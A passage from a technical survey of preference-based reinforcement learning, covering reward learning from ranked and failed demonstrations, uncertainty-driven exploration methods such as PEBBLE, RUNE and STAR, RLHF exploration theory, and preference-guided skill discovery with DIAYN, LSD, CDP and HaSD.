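McKinney's results seem to favour poor trajectories, while the HalfCheetah results from T-REX favour better ones. This is because T-REX keeps the bad trajectories when it adds better ones. The worst 24 demonstrations include the worst nine, so the better set still shows the robot crawling as well as moving faster. McKinney's experiment fixes the number of comparisons, so each extra comparison of fast running replaces one that could have involved slow running.

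A new agent behaves poorly at first and improves gradually, so the reward has to rank poor and mediocre behaviour correctly. T-REX covers this stage well because its demonstrations come from closely spaced points early in another agent's training. It relies on extrapolation only later, once its agent outperforms the demonstrations. With a sampler budget of 8 million steps, the labels mostly cover good behaviour that a relearner may never reach.

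Contrasting good and bad behaviour only helps if the examples include what the agent will do. The robot-arm trajectories varied greatly in quality, but hardly any showed the spoon past the mouth, where the policy later moved it.

The two HalfCheetah studies differ in more than their trajectories, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. T-REX used five reward networks, correct rankings and a hand-written penalty for forceful movement, while McKinney's rewards used one network and noisy labels. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between their results. Still, the idea that training data needs contrast along the agent's path fits both studies' results better than the idea that one kind of trajectory, skilled or unskilled, simply makes better rewards.

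### Using failures as data

If contrast matters, failed attempts should be useful, and they are easy to collect. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give every step in a set of low-quality trajectories the lowest possible reward and train the reward model on this data before collecting any human preferences. Across various simulated robot tasks, this at least matched the best existing methods and often did significantly better. These reward labels are crude because a failed attempt can include good steps, but later preferences can correct them.

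*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Jason Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that fits one reward to preferences, good demonstrations and failed ones. The method assumes that anything the agent does is worse than a good demonstration and better than a failed one. It also uses any ranking within each group. With preferences and good demonstrations, LEOPARD beat two existing ways of combining them in all four test tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant, over 16 random seeds.

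Adding failed demonstrations did not always help. Preferences combined with good demonstrations worked best in HalfCheetah, while good demonstrations alone worked best in Ant and in a spacecraft-landing task. The full mixture, including failures, did best only in a grid task with a cliff. Jason Brown and colleagues call these results mixed and noisy. They also kept the total amount of feedback roughly constant, so each failed demonstration replaced other feedback. Failed demonstrations may be redundant because an untrained agent already produces plenty of bad behaviour for comparison.

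Failed demonstrations can also be misleading in the cliff task. An agent there can easily do just as badly, so it would be wrong to assume its behaviour is always better. The researchers had to change the rule for this task and compare failures only with good demonstrations.

Failures are more of a problem for imitation, which copies whatever it is given. Liang and colleagues found that even small amounts of poor or irrelevant data made imitating robots worse. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning inside a learned simulation, using a block-pushing task. Adding 8,000 failed trajectories lowered the success rate of imitation from 15.1% to 13.6%, but raised the average success rate of reinforcement learning from 17.3% to 18.5%, a gain small enough to be chance. The failures also made the simulation less likely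 to show a success where noisy actions would really have failed, an error that a policy could have exploited.

Past failures can also guide an agent while it trains. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) adds a reward for staying close to earlier successes and away from earlier failures. This reward made training much faster, and in deterministic environments it provably doesn't change the best policy. The method still needs a reliable signal of success, which a reward learned from preferences may not provide.

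### Weak answers that improve a stronger language model

Language models can also learn from contrasts between poor examples. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation, a method from Rafailov and colleagues that needs no reward model. In one experiment, a model initially averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading.

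Training on the preference took the model far beyond both examples, as with T-REX. This can be dangerous, because the comparison taught the model that more headings are better but not how many are too many. If the person preferred six headings to 80, comparing the two would have supplied that limit.

The same approach also worked at a larger scale. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 57.5. Training it instead on a dataset built with much stronger models, including GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

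They then varied the quality of both answers, using all 21 pairings of seven models. A larger quality gap between the answers led to more improvement, but the benefit levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Once the preferred answers were as good as those of the model being trained, their quality mattered much less. Preferred answers from a much weaker model still helped, but less than the gap alone would suggest.

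Two pairings made the model worse. In both, a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, so all the answers were much better than the trained model's own. Geng and colleagues suspect that training made both preferred and rejected answers less likely, and so discouraged good behaviour. The mechanism proposed for HalfCheetah is different, but in both cases comparisons among very good examples were a poor guide for a learner that was not yet good.

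### Comparisons without an agent

All of these methods need an agent or a person to produce the trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) invents them instead. It describes each trajectory by a few features and picks values evenly across each feature's possible range. It then collects preferences between pairs of these imagined trajectories, which differ in at most two features so that they are easier to compare. From these preferences it learns a weight for each feature, and the weights determine the reward.

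Many of the imagined trajectories are physically impossible, but they cover the whole range, including behaviour that no existing agent shows. For the feeding task, researchers could use such a method to ask people about a spoon behind the head before any robot had put one there. The answers would help only if the features included the distance from the spoon to the mouth, because with only the signed position, no single weight could make the reward highest at the mouth. So someone has to know which features matter, whereas T-REX can learn them from the demonstrations.

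## Exploration under a learned reward: seeking or avoiding uncertain states

Few methods can collect feedback on behaviour that no agent has shown. Usually people judge trajectories that the agent produced while exploring, so they can correct the reward only for behaviour the agent has already tried. After the first labels, the agent explores by following the learned reward, which can lead it towards that reward's errors and away from good behaviour.

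Labelling during training tends to correct the scores of behaviour the reward model overrates, but it can miss behaviour the model underrates. Suppose the reward model for the table-cleaning arm scores holding the sponge against the camera too high and wiping along the table's edge too low. Training draws the arm to the camera, where new labels can correct the score. The arm rarely goes near the edge, so nobody compares clips of it there, and the low score can last for the whole run. Rewarding the agent for exploring is one way to show the labeller underrated behaviour.

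### Exploring before the first label

In PEBBLE, the exploration phase that Lee and colleagues put before the first label lasts about 10,000 steps. In each state s, the agent earns

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

where sᵏ is the k-th closest state among those it has already visited. A state at a distance of 1 from this neighbour earns 0 and a state at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.3. The bonus is a practical substitute for the entropy of the visited states, which is too hard to compute directly and is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly.

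Labelling then begins, and PEBBLE trains the agent on both stored and new experience. Each step is stored with the score the reward model gave it at the time. If labels have since lowered the score for holding the sponge against the camera from 0.9 to 0.1, thousands of stored steps may still have a score of 0.9, and the agent would keep learning from a mistake that people have already corrected. PEBBLE therefore rescores all stored steps whenever the reward model changes.

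Lee and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing pairs for the labeller: at random, by how much three reward models disagree, and by how close the predicted preference is to 50%. Both uncertainty-based methods beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot, but not on two simpler robots.

To see what each part adds, Lee and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with a fixed budget of 1,400 labels, running each version of their method ten times. Rescoring stored steps improved performance significantly. Adding the pre-training made the robot learn faster and reach a higher final score. They attribute this to the variety of the clips, which lets the same number of labels produce a better reward. But the agent also starts with a more capable policy and more stored experience, and the test doesn't separate these effects. The same pre-training also helped a version of Christiano and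 colleagues' method on two of three robots.

PEBBLE's demonstration against reward exploitation compared human feedback with a hand-written reward. An agent trained on a benchmark's hand-written reward for walking earned the maximum score while using only one of its two legs. With 200 labels from a person, PEBBLE trained the same robot to walk on both. This shows that labels given during training can capture something the hand-written reward left out. The experiment did not include a frozen learned reward, so the evidence that continued labelling prevents exploitation of a learned reward comes mainly from the Atari games.

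### Adding or subtracting the disagreement

Once the agent follows a learned reward, it can use a reward ensemble to find the states about which that reward is uncertain. Suppose three reward models score two states as follows:

| State | Three scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + half | Mean − half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.1, 0.3, 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.31 |

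The means are equal. Adding half the standard deviation makes the agent prefer B, and subtracting it makes the agent prefer A.

Adding an uncertainty bonus to the learned reward is right if someone will label what the agent finds. Suppose state A is worth 0.6 per step, and state B is worth 1.4 with a probability of one third and 0.2 otherwise. If labels reveal B's value after a visit, the agent can stay at B if it is worth 1.4 and return to A if it isn't. It then earns 0.87 per step on average, compared with 0.6 if it never tries B.

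Once labelling ends, visiting B can no longer improve the reward model. The agent also has a reason to avoid states like B, because the highest-scoring state among many tends to be overrated. If the three models make independent errors, their mean is typically off by about 0.33 for a state like B and 0.05 for a state like A. Among 100 equally good states, the one with the highest mean is then overrated by about 0.83 if all are like B, and by about 0.12 if all are like A. Planning for the worst reward that fits the labels has a proven guarantee, and subtracting the disagreement is a rough version of this method.

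*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (2024)* gives one method for language models that can either seek or avoid uncertainty. It favours reward functions under which the best policy would do well while new labels are coming in, and ones under which it would do badly when the labels are fixed. Neither approach helps with an error that all the reward models share.

In practice, the choice is less clear, because even while labelling continues, people label only a small part of what an agent does (less than 1% in the Atari experiments). Sending the agent to uncertain states is therefore most useful if the query selection also favours uncertain clips.

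### RUNE: a small bonus that fades

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. Their method, RUNE, runs on top of PEBBLE, selects pairs by disagreement and trains the agent on

$$r_t=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+w_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad w_t=w_0(1-\rho)^t$$

The mean and standard deviation come from three reward models. The weight starts at w₀ = 0.05, a tenth of the weight in the example above, so B would lead A by only about 0.02. Each model's score lies between −1 and 1, which keeps the bonus below 0.05. The weight also shrinks during training, halving about every 69,000 steps at the slowest rate tested.

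The experiments cover seven robot-arm tasks, each with two label budgets, and a program provides the labels. The table gives the success rate at the end of training without and with the bonus, averaged over five runs. Button Press uses a different base algorithm, PrefPPO.

| Task | Larger budget | Success | Smaller budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% → 100% | 5,000 | 94% → 99% |
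| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% → 100% | 5,000 | 80% → 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% → 80% | 2,500 | 64% → 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% → 100% | 2,000 | 90% → 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% → 100% | 500 | 80% → 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% → 100% | 500 | 86% → 99% |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 46% → 64% | 10,000 | 35% → 51% |

The bonus never lowered average success. Across the six PEBBLE tasks, it raised success from 90% to 97% with the larger budgets and from 82% to 95% with the smaller ones. But the evidence for any single task is weak. Two of the 80% figures have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what you get when four runs always succeed and one always fails. In those two cases, the whole gain comes from the one failing run succeeding with the bonus.

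The gain was larger with a smaller budget, even though labelling then stops earlier in training, which should make seeking uncertainty less useful. This is probably because the bonus has a small, shrinking weight, so it can have most of its effect while people are still labelling and do little harm afterwards.

Liang, Shu and colleagues also tried bonuses that ignore the reward model, which rewarded the agent for reaching states that it rarely visited or predicted badly. These bonuses made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE was faster still. On one task, RUNE's learned reward was also closer to the true reward by the EPIC distance. However, the distance was measured on states visited by a random policy, and the results of Tien and colleagues show that the advantage may not hold on states that a trained policy reaches.

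*SENIOR (2025)*, another method for robots, gives the agent a bonus for visiting states that are common in the behaviour people preferred but rare in its own recent experience. It estimates how common a state is in each and divides the first by the second. A state that makes up 10% of the preferred behaviour and 2% of the agent's experience gets a ratio of 5, so the bonus is large. This keeps the agent from exploring unfamiliar behaviour that people dislike, but it can't favour a state that appears in none of the preferred clips, such as the table's edge in the earlier example.

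### Acrobatic drones: a bonus that depends on the ensemble

Merk, Geles and colleagues, in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, trained a drone to fly repeated vertical loops. The study's later version, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), shows that an uncertainty bonus can help one robot and apparently harm another.

Their method, REC, starts from a preference-learning method with PEBBLE's pre-training and makes three changes:

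1. It takes the ensemble's uncertainty into account when predicting labels. If two trajectories have mean rewards of 3 and 1, the model predicts that the labeller prefers the first with a probability of 99.8% if each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 76% if each has a standard deviation of 2.
2. It adds a random, always positive bonus that is larger where the models disagree more.
3. Before each reward update, it tests every model on the newest labels and restarts the worst one from random weights.

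The bonus in the second step averages about 0.8 standard deviations, 16 times RUNE's starting weight. REC also trains the ensemble to keep its average disagreement on labelled data near a fixed target. This prevents the models from becoming identical, but it also means the bonus may not disappear as labels are added.

The researchers added the changes one at a time, using 1,000 labels from a program. The table gives the best average score over three runs for the drone and for a simulated walking robot.

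| Training | Drone | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432.4 | 930.7 |
| Standard preference learning | 238.9 | 719.0 |
| + uncertainty in predicted labels | 281.0 | 777.5 |
| + bonus for disagreement | 153.9 | 829.4 |
| + restarting the worst model | 382.4 | 815.1 |

REC reached 88.4% of the drone's score with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for standard preference learning. The bonus raised the walking robot's score but nearly halved the drone's unless the researchers also restarted the worst models. They argue that restarting keeps poor models from distorting the ensemble and keeps the models diverse. Without restarts, the models' disagreement may no longer identify states about which the labels provide little information.

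These differences are uncertain, since the drone's scores in the middle three rows have standard deviations between 157 and 188 over three runs. The study also didn't test restarting models without the bonus. So we can't tell from the table whether the bonus helped the drone, even though one of the largest gains on both robots is attributed to it in the study's discussion.

A person then replaced the program and gave 1,000 usable labels. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Although this person had designed the hand-written reward, their labels agreed with it on only 60.7% of the pairs that weren't ties. The study attributes this to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which are easy to see but hard to write into a reward. The 88.4% figure therefore measures how well REC recovers a reward that often disagreed with its designer's own preferences. The policy trained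 on the human labels flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. With new labels, the drone also learned to fly a vertical figure of eight.

### Pairs that people can tell apart

Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree can make the labeller's job harder. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the models are equally uncertain about every clip, their predicted preferences vary most for pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards.

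For example, suppose three models estimate the difference between two clips' total rewards with errors of −1, 0 and +1. If the true difference is 0, they predict that the labeller prefers the first clip with probabilities of 27%, 50% and 73%. If the true difference is 5, they predict 98.2%, 99.3% and 99.8%. The spread in their reward estimates is the same in both cases, but the spread in their predictions is nearly 30 times larger in the first. In tests with people, Mu and colleagues found that labels matched the true reward less often as the difference between the clips shrank.

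The proof's assumption matters because models are often much less certain about unfamiliar behaviour. Selecting clips by disagreement may then favour ones that a person can easily tell apart. But in the simulated tasks that Mu and colleagues tested, it mostly favoured similar ones.

S-EPOA begins by training distinct skills without labels, using a reward for diversity. It also trains a network R to predict how much learned reward each skill z earns. It then chooses the pairs of clips with the highest value of

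$$\left(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\right)\left(1+\text{disagreement}\right)$$

with both the difference and the disagreement scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with a disagreement of 0.9 but a difference of only 0.1 gets 2.09. A pair with a disagreement of 0.5 and a difference of 0.7 gets 2.55, so S-EPOA asks about the second pair.

In most experiments, a program labeled the pairs, choosing at random when the two trajectories' true rewards were too close. In the noisiest setting, this meant that they differed by less than 30% of the agent's recent average. The table shows how many of the selected pairs the program could distinguish.

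| Task | Selected by disagreement | Selected by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

Since a random label is wrong about half the time, roughly 38% of the labels for the two-legged walker would be wrong when choosing pairs by disagreement, and 27% when using S-EPOA. The improvement is much smaller for the four-legged robot, and more than half of the selected pairs remain indistinguishable in every task. In a separate test, people also found S-EPOA's pairs easier to judge.

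S-EPOA learned better than PEBBLE, RUNE and two other methods in most of the simulated tasks with noisy labels. With 500 labels, S-EPOA scored 444 and SURF, a method that gets more training data out of each label, scored 404. With 10,000 labels, S-EPOA scored 569 and SURF scored 468, but S-EPOA's standard deviation of 197 makes that gap hard to interpret. S-EPOA also uses SURF's data augmentation. Without it, S-EPOA fell short in much the same way as PEBBLE, so the skills alone don't explain its results.

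S-EPOA's selection rule also has a weakness when the reward model is confidently wrong. In the drawer experiments, one visual reward model gave almost the same average score for opening the right drawer and the wrong one. If two skills opened different drawers, R would predict nearly equal rewards for them, and S-EPOA would give the pair low priority. Yet a person could easily tell the two clips apart, and their label would correct a serious error.

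### Caution when labels are scarce

With only 100 labels, almost everything the agent tries will stay unlabelled, so caution may help even before labelling ends. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that reinforce each other when labels are scarce.

The first is overfitting in the reward model. If a label says that one clip is better than another, the usual Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, without limit. A few labels can therefore produce extreme scores. STAR treats each label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong, which makes the best-fitting gap finite:

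$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which has a weaker effect because the loss still falls slightly as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues found that more smoothing (a larger ε) worked better on tasks with fewer labels.

The second error arises when the agent estimates an action's long-term value by adding the learned reward to the highest estimated value among the actions in the next state. Suppose that state has ten actions, each worth 5, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 6.5. The agent includes this excess in its value estimate for the previous state, and can repeat the mistake at every step.

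STAR adds a second value estimate that uses only states and actions in the agent's stored experience, and penalises the policy for moving away from actions that score highly under this estimate. In a running task, STAR overestimated the value of its policy by 7%, compared with 32% for SURF and 25% for another method, MRN. Bai and colleagues compared each estimate with the true reward the policy later earned, so these figures can include errors in the learned reward as well as errors in estimating its long-term total.

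| Version of STAR | Running (score) | Opening a window | Sweeping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without label smoothing | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the policy penalty | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

Both parts of STAR helped on all three tasks. The running and window tasks used only 100 labels each, and the sweeping task used 4,000. Across six tasks, STAR averaged 94% of the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN and 53% for PEBBLE.

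These results complicate the rule that an agent should seek uncertainty until labelling ends. STAR still starts with unlabelled exploration and asks people about uncertain trajectories, but its policy is cautious and stays closer to actions it has already tried. Bai and colleagues didn't compare STAR with RUNE, so we don't know whether caution or a small bonus works better with the same few labels.

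### Online exploration in language models

A language model explores by writing answers it rarely gives. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF (2025)* points out that online training usually relies on the model's own randomness to produce these answers. Adding a bonus for uncertain answers may improve on this, depending on which answers people then compare.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, which draws both answers in each pair from the current policy. The paper gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Suppose the first pair happens to be Y and Z. Comparing them leaves it uncertain how either compares with X, so the method's optimism raises the probability of both. The next pair is then almost certainly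 Y and Z again, and another comparison between them gives no information about X.

The proof shows how long this can last. If the first policy chooses evenly, its first two answers miss X with probability 4/9. After that, each draw produces X with probability at most exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The probability of missing X in exp(r_max/β) further draws is about 1/e, so the probability of missing it throughout is about 16%. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy could stay at least 0.5 below the best achievable penalised reward for 11,000 comparisons.

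Comparing each new answer with one from the starting policy would work in this example but can fail in another. Suppose the starting policy nearly always gives an answer worth 0, and two better answers are worth 10 and 8. People would almost always prefer either of them to the usual answer, so these comparisons would hardly show which of the two is better, but comparing them directly would.

Li and Yan therefore compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard for new answers rises as the policy improves. They prove that total regret over T rounds then grows as T to the power (β+1)/(β+2), or about √T when β is small, with no exponential dependence on the other quantities. The proof covers a fixed list of answers without prompts, so it is far from a guarantee for a real language model. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing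 with an explicit uncertainty bonus and extends the analysis to penalties other than KL. For a third of its pairs, the drone study similarly matched a recent trajectory with one from before the last reward update.

Other work addresses different limits of these methods. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* describes work that avoids the exponential dependence on the largest reward by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning (2025)* notes that finding the policy with the largest exploration bonus can be intractable even in a small environment with known rules, and uses randomised exploration instead.

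A strong KL penalty may make it unnecessary to either reward or penalize uncertainty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, train on the current best estimate of the reward and compare the resulting policy's answers with the starting policy's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty with weight β keeps each answer's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its starting value. At β = 1, no answer falls below 37% of its starting probability, so the policy keeps trying all of them without a bonus. This limit also keeps the policy from concentrating on one overrated answer. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed set of labels.

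Their bound on total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it contains the factor exp(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. The bound is too large to be useful at those values, but greedy sampling may still work well because the bound only describes the worst case. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as more complicated methods that add or subtract uncertainty.

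## Skill discovery: how the number of preference labels limits the skills

An exploration bonus helps an agent find one good policy, whereas skill discovery trains many policies, or skills, at once to behave differently from one another. Some of them are therefore likely to end up in states that nobody has labelled. Preference labels can steer the skills towards useful behaviour, but only if there are enough labels to cover what all the skills do.

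### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, a method that rewards skills for being distinguishable. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code z at random and run the policy with that code for one episode.
2. Use a classifier q to estimate, from each state the agent visits, how likely each code is.
3. Give the agent a high reward in states where the classifier assigns a high probability to the correct code.
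4. Train the classifier on the new states and the policy on the new rewards.

The reward is

$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z. With ten equally likely codes, a classifier that can only guess gives the correct code a probability of 0.1, and the reward is zero. The reward rises to 1.61 at a probability of 50% and 2.29 at 99%, and it can never exceed 2.30.

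DIAYN also encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which keeps the skills further apart. In HalfCheetah, it found skills for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, but also for doing flips and falling over. Robots later learned benchmark tasks faster when they started from their best skill, and a controller that switched between skills got HalfCheetah over hurdles.

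The cap on the reward is a weakness because the agent gains little from learning harder skills once the classifier can tell its easy ones apart. Suppose a four-legged robot lifts its legs differently for each code, and the classifier gives the correct code a probability of 99%. Running in ten different directions instead could add at most 0.01 to the reward per step, and running is much harder to learn. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference in states is enough to tell two skills apart. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), Park, Choi and colleagues gave DIAYN continuous codes, and the four-legged robot Ant learned only to hold various postures on the spot.

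*Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that rewards of this kind also discourage exploration. The classifier has no data on states that no skill has visited, so it gives every code the same probability there and the reward is zero. The agent gets more reward by staying where its skills are already easy to recognise.

### Skills that travel far

Park and colleagues' own method, LSD, rewards distance instead. It trains a network φ that maps each state to a point in the same space as the codes, and it treats the code z as a direction in that space. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns

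$$r=(\varphi(s')-\varphi(s))^{\top}z\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert\ \text{ for all states }x,y$$

The reward is high when the step moves φ(s) far in the direction of z. Without the constraint on the right, training could raise the reward without limit by making φ magnify a tiny movement.

For a code of length 1, a robot that runs 10 units can earn at most 10, and one that only changes its posture by 0.5 can earn at most 0.5. The step rewards add up to the displacement between the first state and the last, so pacing back and forth earns nothing overall, unlike in the Atari example where the character paced in front of a key.

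With LSD, Ant learned to travel far from its starting point in almost every direction, and a simulated humanoid learned to walk or run in many directions. When Park and colleagues used 16 discrete codes instead of continuous ones, Ant learned five ways of moving around, six of rotating, three poses and two flips.

An agent could exploit even this reward if the codes were badly chosen. Suppose four skills have the codes (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and so on. If all four make the same 10-unit run and φ maps it to a displacement of (5,5,5,5), each earns 5, even though the skills are identical. Park and colleagues replace the zeros with −1/3, so the four codes add up to zero. A run that all the skills share then earns zero on average, for any φ.

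### Diverse skills that nobody wants

The DIAYN and LSD rewards contain no information about what people want. If the table-cleaning arm sweeps a cup off the table, LSD gives the arm a high reward because the cup travels a long way. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a cheetah robot that learned to roll in all directions because rolling made its skills more diverse.

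Many skills are useless rather than dangerous. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) points out that LSD's distance treats every part of the state equally, so a robot arm can earn reward either by waving its joints or by moving an object. Its own method gives more weight to movement in parts of the state that are hard to control, such as objects. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that skills trained to be distinguishable generally don't include the best policy for every possible task. Under some assumptions, though, these skills provide the best starting point when the later task could be any task, including the least favourable one.

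A designer can narrow the search by hand, for example by measuring diversity only in the robot's position on the floor. The robot then learns to go to different places, but the designer has to know which measurements matter, and the robot can still learn to go somewhere dangerous.

### Preferences that choose the destination

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, use preference labels to decide where skills should go. Their method, CDP, repeats these steps while the agent explores:

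1. Collect preference labels on pairs of segments and fit a reward model to them.
2. Scale the learned reward to lie between 0 and 1, and keep every visited state that scores at least β. These states form the *preferred region*.
3. Train a second network to divide the region among the codes, so that each code stands for a different part of it.
4. Reward the agent for reaching states with a high learned reward, states it has rarely visited, and the part of the region that belongs to its code.

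A final phase then trains each skill to reach its own part of the region.

In a square room where the true reward favoured the top right corner, all of CDP's skills went to that corner, while skills learned without preferences spread over the whole room. In this test, the agent was given the true reward and complete coverage of the room. In a second test, the agent had to explore for itself and learn the reward from labels. It visited more high-reward states than an agent that used the learned reward to explore but had no preferred region.

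In HalfCheetah, where the labels favoured running backwards, CDP initially found no relevant skills because it measured diversity across all the joint positions and velocities. It succeeded when it measured diversity in the last hidden layer of the reward model instead. The agent then learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when the researchers specified speed by hand. The labels therefore helped identify which differences between skills mattered, as well as which behaviour was better.

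The threshold β sets how selective the region is. In HalfCheetah, a low β produced skills that covered only short distances, and a high β produced skills that went further but at similar speeds. Speeds varied most at β = 0.5.

A single policy tends to exploit whichever error in the reward model gives it the most reward. CDP instead spreads its skills over the whole preferred region, so if a tenth of that region was included by mistake, about a tenth of the skills may learn to go to the wrong place.

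### A safe destination by a dangerous route

A robot can also reach a place people prefer by a route they dislike. CDP's final phase rewards a skill for being in its part of the region, regardless of how it got there. If a hazard lies in between, the direct route through it brings the reward sooner than a detour. People compare stretches of movement, so their labels may have reflected a dislike of the hazard, but CDP uses the labels at this stage only to choose destinations. In a later comparison, CDP's skills reached safe places but crossed hazards to get to some of them.

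Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, illustrate the problem with a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. Their second method, HaSD, applies the learned reward at every step of a skill:

$$r=\alpha\,\hat r(s,a)+(\varphi(s')-\varphi(s))^{\top}z$$

The first term is the reward learned from preferences, and the second is LSD's diversity reward. The weight α sets how much diversity the agent gives up to earn more learned reward. The following example uses invented numbers to show three ways a skill could behave when its code points towards the far side of a hazard.

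| Behaviour | Diversity reward | Learned reward | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 0.2 | Total, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight through the hazard | 1.0 | −2 | **1.0** | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Go around it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.8 |
| Go to the labeller's favourite spot | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **1.1** |

At α = 0, the labels have no effect on the skill. At α = 0.2, the skill covers slightly less distance to avoid the hazard. At α = 1, it goes to the preferred spot regardless of its code, and if the other skills do the same, the set loses its variety.

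Hussonnois and colleagues used α = 0.2 in all their experiments with HaSD. Finding a good value by trial and error could require new labels for every attempt, so they also trained a version that takes α as an input, which lets the user choose α after training. They trained it on values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. It also worked for values in between, such as 0.4, but failed outside that range.

### Navigation with 40 to 1,400 labels

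In the main test, the agent starts in the centre of a circular room with four hazardous areas and moves for 75 steps. At each step, the true reward is the agent's distance from the start plus the length of the step, minus 1 if the agent is in a hazardous area. A program labels pairs of 25-step segments according to this reward. Like PEBBLE, HaSD starts without labels. It trains on diversity alone for the first 30,000 steps.

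The researchers drew 2,000 skills from each method and measured how much of the room the skills covered and how much true reward they earned. The researchers call this second measure alignment. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards. With no limit on the number of labels, HaSD's skills mostly avoided the hazards and still covered the safe areas well.

HaSD was also compared with an adapted version of SMERL, an earlier method. SMERL trains the agent to earn as much task reward as possible, and adds a diversity reward only to trajectories whose total task reward is close to the best achievable. With a reward learned from preferences, SMERL's alignment was slightly higher than HaSD's, but its skills covered much less of the room.

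When Hussonnois and colleagues limited HaSD to 1,400, 400 and 40 preference labels, alignment fell with each reduction. With 40 labels, it was about the same as for LSD, which uses none.

A rough calculation suggests why the reward model learns so little from 40 labels. Suppose a random segment has a 10% chance of touching a given hazard. A label is most informative about that hazard when exactly one of the two segments touches it, which happens in 18% of pairs. That is about 7 of 40 labels, or about 250 of 1,400. The segments in those 7 pairs also differ in how far they travel, and a long run through a hazard can earn more true reward than a short safe one. The reward model may therefore learn that distance is good, which LSD already encourages, without learning where the hazards are.

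The measured loss in alignment is fairly small. Hussonnois and colleagues plot alignment for all these budgets on a scale from 0.88 to 1.00, which suggests that going from unlimited labels to 40 lowers it by at most 0.12. But the true reward increases with distance as well as safety, so a skill can score well while crossing a hazard. A small drop in alignment can therefore hide a large change in how often the skills are unsafe.

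### Why SMERL suffers more from a poor reward

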